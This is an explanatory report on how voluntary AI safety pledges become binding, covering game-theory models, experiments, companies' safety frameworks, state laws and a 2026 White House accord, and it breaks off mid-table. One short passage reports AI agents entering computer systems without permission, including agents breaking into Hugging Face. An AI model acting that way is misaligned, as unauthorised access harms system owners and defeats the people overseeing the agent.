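# Collective commitments on AI safety standards and benefit sharing: how voluntary pledges become binding

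## What makes a pledge binding

A collective commitment scheme is a joint promise by several states or firms, in which each one's duties depend on who else takes part. In AI policy, such a promise can cover safety, benefit sharing or both. The safety part commits participants to standards for building and releasing AI systems, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the company can use it. The benefit-sharing part commits them to pass on some of what they gain from AI, as money, technology or access, to people and countries that would otherwise get little of it. One reason to combine the two is that a share of the benefits gives a hesitant party something to lose by staying out.

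In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the heads of other American AI firms then voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The obstacle, according to the paper, is that even a firm that sincerely agrees everyone ought to slow down may reason that if it does so, a rival will press ahead.

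### Six developers and one safety measure

Suppose six companies of equal size are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the most capable level. A safety measure costs each company that adopts it 10 in delay and lost sales. Each adoption also lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which is worth 3 to each of the six companies, including the adopter. If all six adopt the measure, each gains 18 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 8. If only one adopts it, that company gains 3 at a cost of 10, for a net loss of 7.

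Acting leaves a company 7 worse off than holding back, whatever the others do. If *k* other companies act, a company that also acts ends up with 3(*k* + 1) − 10, which is 3*k* − 7, and a company that holds back ends up with 3*k*. So all six hold back and each gets 0, when each could have had 8 if all had acted. A joint statement signed by all six does not change these payoffs. Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and a party that gains from others' restraint without contributing a free rider. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, describes safety investment in these terms, saying that each actor benefits when others invest and prefers that others bear the cost.

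The figures are illustrative, but the form is standard. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) use it for laboratory experiments in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*. In their notation, each contribution is worth *b* to every player and costs the contributor *c*, where *c* is more than *b* but less than *b* times the number of players. Here *b* is 3, *c* is 10, and *b* times the number of players is 18.

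This argument depends on the 3 being smaller than the 10. A developer that stood to lose enough from a disaster would act without any pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm can gain by abandoning on its own) when the risk is low, and restraint is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and a pledge looks most useful there because the firms mainly need to settle on the same one.

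*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has a simpler version for two rivals. If a kept agreement is worth 1 and losing the race is worth 0, neither rival expects to gain by breaking the agreement as long as the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of winning after breaking first and by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, is below 1. If winning were worth 3 and the first to break had a 60 per cent chance of winning, the agreement would hold by itself once the chance of catastrophe passed about 44 per cent, which is high. A developer that thinks the danger is smaller, or expects most of the damage to fall on other people, has incentives closer to those in the six-player game.

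### Participation thresholds

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if named others act, or if a stated event occurs. The most common form in group agreements is the participation threshold, the number or share of participants that must join before the duties begin. The table shows how one developer's payoff depends on the number of others willing to take part. It assumes for now that signatories keep their word and that nobody acts if the threshold is not met.

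| Others willing | No scheme: act / hold back | Threshold of four: sign / refuse | Threshold of six: sign / refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | −4 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | −1 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 2 / 9 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 5 / 12 | 5 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 | 8 / 15 | 8 / 15 | 8 / 0 |

With a threshold of four, nobody pays 10 for a scheme too small to repay it. If exactly four sign, each signatory nets 2 and each of the two outsiders collects 12. A signatory that left would collapse the scheme and drop from 2 to 0, and an outsider that joined would drop from 12 to 5. McEvoy and colleagues call a coalition stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. They show that the only stable size is the smallest one that repays its members' contributions, which is *c*/*b* rounded up. Here that is 10/3 rounded up, or four. A voluntary coalition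 of five would lose a member, because the leaver would move from 5 to 12 and the remaining four would still gain from continuing.

This is better than nothing, but the six companies together gain only 32 out of a possible 48, and most of the 32 goes to the two that did no work. There are also fifteen ways to choose the four companies that do the work, and every company would rather be one of the two left out.

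A threshold of six prevents free riding, because no one exercises restraint until all six have signed. Each then nets 8. But a single refusal, for whatever reason, blocks the scheme for everyone.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains why the second arrangement is more fragile than it looks. He imagines a town that must build a dike against a flood. A townsman may stay home because he fears wasting his effort on a dike that never gets high enough, or because he expects the others to build it without him. An assurance contract, a promise to contribute that takes effect only if enough others promise too, removes the fear of wasted effort but not the temptation to free ride. In Tabarrok's example, a contributor to a finished dike gets 900 and a neighbour who stayed home gets 950. The mayor can remove that temptation too by announcing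 that work will start only when everyone agrees.

But "nobody signs" is still an equilibrium. A townsman who expects even one neighbour to refuse gains nothing by signing, and if signing takes any effort, even a walk to the town hall, he has a reason not to. His neighbours can predict this and have the same reason not to sign, so the pledge fails because people expect it to.

Tabarrok's remedy is a refund bonus, a small sum that an organiser promises to pay everyone who signs if the scheme falls short. In the six-developer game, suppose a sponsor offers 1 to each signatory if fewer than six sign. If the other five sign, a developer gets 8 by signing and 0 by holding out. Otherwise it gets 1 by signing and 0 by holding out, so signing is best whatever it believes about the others. All six sign and the sponsor pays nothing. The most the sponsor could have to pay is 5, if five sign and one holds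 out.

Two weaknesses matter for AI. First, the bonus cannot attract a company that would lose if the scheme succeeded, such as one that values the lower accident risk at 1 where the others value it at 3. If every company took part, that company would give up 10 to gain 6. Second, Tabarrok's basic result assumes that the organiser knows what the good is worth to each participant, but how much a developer values industry-wide safety is highly private. When Tabarrok models those values as private and evenly spread over a range, the contract that is most profitable for the organiser succeeds only half the time in a large group.

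Some laboratory evidence supports the bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which contracts with the bonus increased the provision of public goods. Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that his own experiments with the same two economists have also worked, though he invented the mechanism and gives no figures there.

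### Thresholds in the laboratory

The experiments by McEvoy and colleagues come closest to the six-developer game. Players first decided whether to join a coalition. If enough joined, the coalition committed each member to contribute one unit to a public good. Members could not cheat in the baseline version, but in the other version they could, and they had to pay an outside enforcer to audit and fine them.

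In theory, the costly enforcer increases participation and safety, because a small coalition no longer gains enough to pay for enforcement. If enforcement cost each member 3 in the six-developer game, four signatories would lose 1 each, and it would take five to come out ahead. Costly enforcement had the opposite effect in the laboratory, where the higher threshold meant that coalitions formed less often, and a significant number of members cheated even though the fines made cheating unprofitable.

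When the experimenters then required every player to join, instead of only the theoretical minimum, coalitions formed much more often and the group provided significantly more of the public good, with the same rate of cheating as before. This seems to conflict with the finding that higher thresholds do harm, unless what people dislike is carrying free riders. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015) gives some support to that explanation. Its players voted on the membership requirement themselves. The requirement worked very well when the best outcome needed everybody. When it needed only some of the players, others often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have left their members better off. In the table's terms, people seem willing to turn down a 2 when it gives someone else a 12. The paper suggests that a sense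 of unfairness may be the reason.

A threshold can also apply to the total that a group raises, with no rule about who joins. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a game in which groups of six had to raise a common fund to a target over several rounds. In 24 groups every player started with 40 euros, and in 26 groups players started with between 20 and 60 euros. All 50 groups reached the target. They paid more than the fair share of 12 euros a round at the start and stopped once the goal was safe. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, half the groups reached the target, and groups paid too little until the last rounds. Because results differed so much between two versions of one game, such games are a poor basis for estimating how often real agreements would succeed.

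The laboratory groups are also small and anonymous, and none of their members makes money from delay. A frontier developer that holds a veto over a threshold of six may prefer to use it, or at least to demand concessions for not using it.

### Benefits that outsiders cannot have

All six developers benefit from the lower accident risk, whether or not they signed. An excludable benefit, such as access to a market or to a powerful model, is one that members can withhold from those outside the scheme. If every signatory receives an excludable benefit worth *E*, a developer that signs and acts gets 3*k* − 7 + *E*, while one that stays out still gets 3*k*. Once *E* is more than 7, joining is best whatever the others do, so the scheme needs no threshold and no trust. Tabarrok reaches the same result for his contracts. If only those who sign may use the bridge, everyone signs, regardless of how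 many signatures the contract requires.

To make membership attractive, the benefit must either come from outside the group or cost less to supply than it is worth to members. Governments can provide an outside benefit by reserving public contracts for members. A testing laboratory is a benefit of the second kind if six companies can share one more cheaply than each could build its own. Paying equal members out of their own dues doesn't help, because a member that pays 8 into a common pot and receives 8 from it still has the original loss of 7.

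Payments between unequal members do have some effect, but someone has to enforce them. The economist Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when states must enforce an agreement themselves, compensating payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation they can sustain. When rich countries pay poor ones to take part, the difficulty shifts from reducing their own pollution to keeping up the payments. In an AI scheme, a promise to share benefits is likewise a pledge that can be broken, so adding it to a safety pledge can leave two promises to enforce instead of one.

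Exclusion works better as the club grows. Access to a market is worth nothing if the market has only one company, and may be worth far more than 7 if it has most of the world's buyers. Barrett observes that trade restrictions on non-members work this way, since each state prefers to join if a significant number of others have joined. This supports combining a threshold with an excludable benefit, because the threshold ensures that the club is large enough for exclusion to hurt from the day it starts.

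### Catching those who cheat

A signatory that secretly skips the measure saves 10 but loses the 3 it would have gained from its own action, so it gains 7 by cheating. To deter cheating, the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed 7. The penalty must therefore exceed 7 if an inspector catches every breach, 14 if the inspector catches half, and 70 if the inspector catches one in ten. Since McEvoy and colleagues saw people cheat even when cheating brought no gain on average, these figures are better treated as minimums than as targets.

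A party gains the same 7 whether it cheats or stays out of the agreement. Barrett points out that the worst thing a member can credibly do is to behave as if it had never joined. He concludes that a punishment strong enough to keep parties in the agreement is also strong enough to make them comply with it. An excludable benefit worth more than 7 can therefore deter both cheating and staying out, provided that members notice cheating and withdraw the benefit from cheats. If they notice only half of the cheating, the benefit has to be worth more than 14.

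Detecting violations may be the weak point for AI pledges. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how a country could sign a safety agreement and continue development in secret, through a classified programme or a private company. Fudenberg and Koh add a time lag to their model, so that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Two firms that would have held back if they could see each other's progress may race when they can see only each other's released products.

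Someone must also be willing to carry out the punishment, which is the central problem in Barrett's work on what he calls self-enforcing agreements. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or punish it for cheating, and a state may leave after giving notice. The other members must therefore punish cheats themselves, which usually hurts them too. If they ban trade with a cheat, for example, they lose sales. A greater temptation to cheat requires a harsher punishment, which is less credible, so Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most. He had already built two models of such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994), and in both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

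A standard reply is that parties who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any agreement by threatening to stop cooperating after a breach. Barrett answers that real parties renegotiate. After a breach, the injured members would often do better to resume cooperation than to carry out a threat that also hurts them, and a party considering a breach knows this. Renegotiation does not prevent full cooperation between two parties, but it may among three or more. Barrett grants that cooperation is easier for small groups whose members interact frequently, which is mildly encouraging for an industry with a handful of frontier developers.

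### A model of safety pledges in an AI race

The six-developer game does not account for the speed a company gains by skipping safety work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes this advantage in its model. Two teams compete over about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. In each round, a team can play safe, which costs 1 and moves it forward at speed 1, or play unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward at speed 1.5. An unsafe team risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

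Without pledges, the outcome depends on the size of that risk. At these speeds, if the risk is below one third, the two teams together do better by racing. If it is above about 78 per cent, safe play becomes dominant without pledges. Between those levels, both teams would be better off playing safe, but unsafe play still spreads. Han and colleagues work this out by simulating 100 teams that tend to copy more successful strategies.

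Before the race starts, each pair of teams can pledge to play safe. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. A team may refuse and play safe or unsafe, pledge and keep its word, or pledge and cheat. The most important strategy is conditional. A team using it pledges, plays safe if its partner also pledges, and plays unsafe if the other team refuses. If its partner pledges and then cheats, the team punishes it by slowing it down, which also reduces the team's own speed somewhat.

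This conditional strategy comes to dominate in the lower part of the middle band, where safety would otherwise fail. A team that refuses to pledge gets no head start because its opponents race too, and punishment slows any team that pledges and then cheats. Where the risk is small, teams that openly refuse to pledge come to dominate. The paper counts this as a success because punishing every risk-taker would have suppressed worthwhile innovation. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes cheats. They weaken when punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, and some cheats then survive.

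The result deserves less weight than Han and colleagues give it, mainly because an accident in their model destroys the gains of the team that took the risk and harms nobody else. "Collectively better" therefore means better for the racing teams. If a one-in-four chance of disaster also threatened the public, it would not follow that unsafe development is best left alone at low risk. Han and colleagues also simulate only two teams at a time and leave pledges among larger groups to future work. They assume that partners see a breach and can slow the offender, but a real company has no obvious lawful way to slow a rival. They propose legal contracts for this, and they think their scheme would need far less legal groundwork than the windfall clause, an AI firm's advance commitment to give away part of any extremely large future profits.

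*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives evidence on whether people behave conditionally, as the successful strategy requires. Its 338 online participants played a similar race in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds and about nine on average. Unsafe development moved a participant 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more in every round, but it raised the winner's chance of losing everything, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

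The two researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants who faced a 90 per cent maximum were no safer than those who faced 60, and a person's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices. The rival's last move did predict them. For a participant who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of turning unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe choices more likely, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main specifications. These findings are exploratory, and nobody in the experiment could make a pledge. Still, they fit the idea that people act safely on condition that the other side does too, and they suggest that one defection could spread quickly.

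### From promise to duty

In practice, someone has to impose the penalty for breaking a pledge or provide the benefit for keeping it. A pledge can become binding in several ways, and more than one may apply to the same pledge.

- A condition comes true. The promise names an event, such as the fourth signature, and the duty starts when the event happens. This fixes the starting date but supplies no enforcer.
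- States conclude a treaty. It binds the states that ratify it, under international law, and usually leaves enforcement to the other members.
- The parties sign a contract. The other side can then sue, or go to arbitration if the contract provides for it. Outsiders owe nothing.
- A regulator applies consumer-protection law. A company that advertises a safety promise and breaks it may have deceived its customers, and a regulator can pursue it for that even though the company signed no agreement. The company can usually escape by rewriting the promise.
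- A legislature writes the pledge into a statute. The duty then reaches companies that never signed, as far as the legislature's jurisdiction extends.
- A court rules that an existing promise or a general legal duty already requires the conduct. This depends on someone with the right to sue bringing the case.
- Insurers, buyers or investors make the pledge a condition of doing business. No law obliges the company to comply, but a refused insurance policy or a lost customer can cost it more than a fine.

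These routes change different payoffs in the six-developer game. Contracts and consumer-protection law penalize cheating but leave the outsider's payoff at 12. A statute takes that payoff away, at least from companies that the legislature can reach. Insurers and buyers can give members benefits that outsiders don't get. A treaty can do any of this if its members write it in. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but concedes that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy.

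### Binding and effective

A promise is legally binding if the law obliges a party to keep it, and effective if it changes what the party does. Suppose the six developers had signed a treaty on a different measure, one that imposes a burden of 2 on the developer taking it and still brings a benefit of 3 to each of the six. Every developer would take that measure even if no other did, for a net gain of 1. The treaty would be binding and every developer would comply, but it would not change what any of them did.

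Barrett thinks this may describe much of international law. States comply with their treaties remarkably well, and some scholars infer that enforcement hardly matters. Barrett points out that states would have the same record if they signed only what they were happy to do anyway, or if they kept their obligations too weak to be worth breaking. In a laboratory experiment reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) similarly found that few players joined a coalition when its rules prescribed the most demanding contributions.

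Free riding can therefore survive as low ambition in an agreement that everyone has joined and obeys. Suppose the six developers detect every breach, but the heaviest penalty they would really impose on one another is 5. That is too small to enforce the full measure, because cheating on it gains 7, but it is enough to enforce a half-strength version, where cheating gains only 3.5. Under the weaker version, each company's compliance costs it 5 and gives all six companies 1.5 each. If all six sign and comply, each nets 4, for a total of 24, compared with 48 under the full measure.

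## AI companies' safety pledges since 2023 and the laws that followed

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises had no participation threshold and no penalty. In the six-developer game, they would have changed no developer's payoff, except perhaps through reputation.

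In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour). They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, reward outsiders who report flaws, and guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy and run them. They agreed to label AI-made audio and images, report on each significant new model, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

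The text set no deadlines. Where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the company's own best existing model. Companies need only "work toward" information sharing. They intended the promises to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The others were xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

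*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced by AGORA) required each company to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

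That last promise is the most demanding in either document, and it applies regardless of what competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and it may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reported a complaint that nobody knew how companies would be held accountable for breaking their promises. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, still thought it was too early to legislate.

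### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

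| Signed | Company scores, per cent | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The average across all sixteen companies was 53 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the promises better. The table fits that explanation better than the idea that signing early improved companies' behaviour. The six highest scorers, which average 74 per cent, are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. Inflection, the only July 2023 signatory outside the Forum, scored lower than the average September signatory.

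The weakest area was the security of model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, because Palantir has zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed scores. Ten of the sixteen companies scored zero in the detailed scores.

As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights. The companies had promised to publish reports about their models, but not their security arrangements, which they have some reason to keep secret.

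Other scores are probably too generous. Scores for labelling AI-made content averaged 92 per cent, largely because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which the paper notes they have a commercial incentive to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with government.

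So companies did best where the promised conduct cost little or already paid for itself. The study cannot show how much of the conduct the pledge caused, because it has no measurements from before the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did, partly to show whether they changed anything.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check because it named a document and a date. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had just released their frameworks and Google DeepMind had updated its own. By late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year. The cluster of releases around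 the summit suggests that the deadline changed what companies did, at least in publishing frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework sixteen months after the deadline. Neither company appears to have faced any penalty other than a poor grade.

Existing frameworks are often too vague to hold companies to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and gave low marks. It found that an outsider would struggle to predict a company's decisions from its commitments or tell whether it had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's seven expert reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. These grades are averages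 of personal judgements, and each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. But the reviewers and the paper both found that thresholds are rarely numerical and that it is often unclear who inside the company could stop a release.

Companies also keep rewriting their safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu found that for 64 per cent of material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn what had changed and in which direction. For 30 per cent, the account omitted the subject entirely.

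Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to disclose 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so someone else needs to check the exact percentages. Zhu also found that xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions, a finding that required no fine judgement. By signing the Seoul text, xAI had promised to publish updates, with reasons, whenever it changed its approach.

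### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, predates Seoul. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to put stricter safeguards in place if one of its own models reached a certain level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when capabilities advance faster than safety procedures.

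Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix now makes any delay depend on where competitors stand.

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
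- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but may not delay.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when the race is close and even one serious competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a lead also weakens as the company complies, because every month of delay shrinks the lead.

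Anthropic defends the change mainly with the point about acting alone that the six-developer game illustrates. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

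In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons, based on its experience with the old one. Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, because tests could neither establish nor rule out a serious danger. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had also been slow, and political priorities had shifted towards competition. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which says security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from the national security community.

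Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it says it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it promised to publish safety goals, report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and get outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

Critics reply that a pledge is supposed to hold when it becomes inconvenient. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with producing somewhat stronger safeguards and prompting rivals to write frameworks. But he thinks the new version basically gives up on hard commitments and relies on arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He adds that Anthropic had already changed requirements when they got in the way. The policy's changelog has a possible example. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its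 third level of safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that this level had to stop. Anthropic said the relevant threats didn't warrant protection against such insiders.

In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commenters disagreed about how much Anthropic had originally promised. Some pointed out that earlier writing about such commitments discussed escape clauses and aimed mainly to influence policy. Others replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be an odd way to say that Anthropic would delay only if others did. GovAI's account fits the second reading.

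Anthropic activated the third level of safeguards in its pledge at what it calls reasonable cost, then withdrew the expensive part of the pledge before anything had triggered it. No other party had signed, so Anthropic needed no one's agreement. The pledge did have effects while it lasted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The case suggests that a company can start a norm by itself but is much less likely to sustain an expensive restraint if no one else is bound by it.

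Conditional restraint can still work, as it did in Han and colleagues' race model, but the teams in that model could see what their partners did and punish those who cheated. Anthropic has to judge from outside whether its competitors are safe, and it admits in its appendix that it will often lack the information to do so.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that OpenAI's framework allows adjustments that depend on competitors. If each company waits for proof that the others are safe, they can all wait indefinitely, like the townsmen in Tabarrok's example who expect their neighbours not to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on verifiable terms. The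 Institute says the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

### How publishing a framework became law

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the Institute's findings that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement. The promise to publish a framework is a partial exception, since California and New York have written it into law and the European Union has included a similar duty in a voluntary code.

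Wildeford regards this as a normal path. In aviation, airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily, and regulators later built on them. Trying a practice first shows whether a law requiring it would be workable. Voluntary practices can also gain legal force without a new statute, because courts deciding negligence cases often look at what similar companies do. For the same reason, if the leading developers all drop their pause pledges, a court may have less reason to treat pausing as ordinary care. Wildeford worries about speed, since aviation had decades to develop its standards and an AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it.

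**European Union.** The AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a way to comply. As Zhu explains, companies that sign its safety chapter must maintain a safety and security framework and give each update to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must satisfy the Act by other means. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

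California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, though they decide most of the commitments in it. If they materially modify the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

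New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish a framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. As in California, each company can choose its own thresholds.

Relative to a developer's revenue, the maximum fine is much smaller in California than in Europe. SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which the maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The European maximum is at least fifteen times that share. A developer could plausibly earn more than $1 million by releasing a major model a few days early, so the California penalty alone may not deter a deliberate breach. The penalty could still matter if a court case damaged the company's reputation or alarmed its customers.

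A company can escape a commitment in its framework more easily by rewriting the framework than by breaking it. Under SB 53, a developer that deletes a demanding safeguard must publish the new text and justify the modification, but it need not list every commitment it has changed. Zhu proposes requiring that list. Anthropic's revision of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, published with every edit marked, shows the benefit. Readers could find all five material changes in the marked text, but would have missed two if they had only the company's summaries.

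Anthropic also keeps its legal duties separate from its broader promises. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the statutes in another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the portal that hosts the framework, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's description of the changes.

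Publishing a framework was the least demanding of the main Seoul promises, and California and New York made it a legal duty. The European version is looser, since it applies only to companies that sign the code and requires them to maintain a framework and report updates to the AI Office. Neither state's law includes the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks the developer cannot control. Under California's law, a developer that put this promise in its framework would have to keep it for as long as it remained there, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave it out. At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is again voluntary.

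## The White House accord of 2026 and the planned industry standards body

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026), so the accord also covers today's models.

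The signing followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, entered computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's language on hacking to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

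Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 promises to the White House but not the 2026 accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was at the White House lunch that produced it, according to Arab News' *Trump hails ‘morally binding’ AI self-regulation pledge*.

### Four layers of control

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It describes four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA (2026) reported the dates that the White House announced afterwards.

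| Layer | What each company should do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
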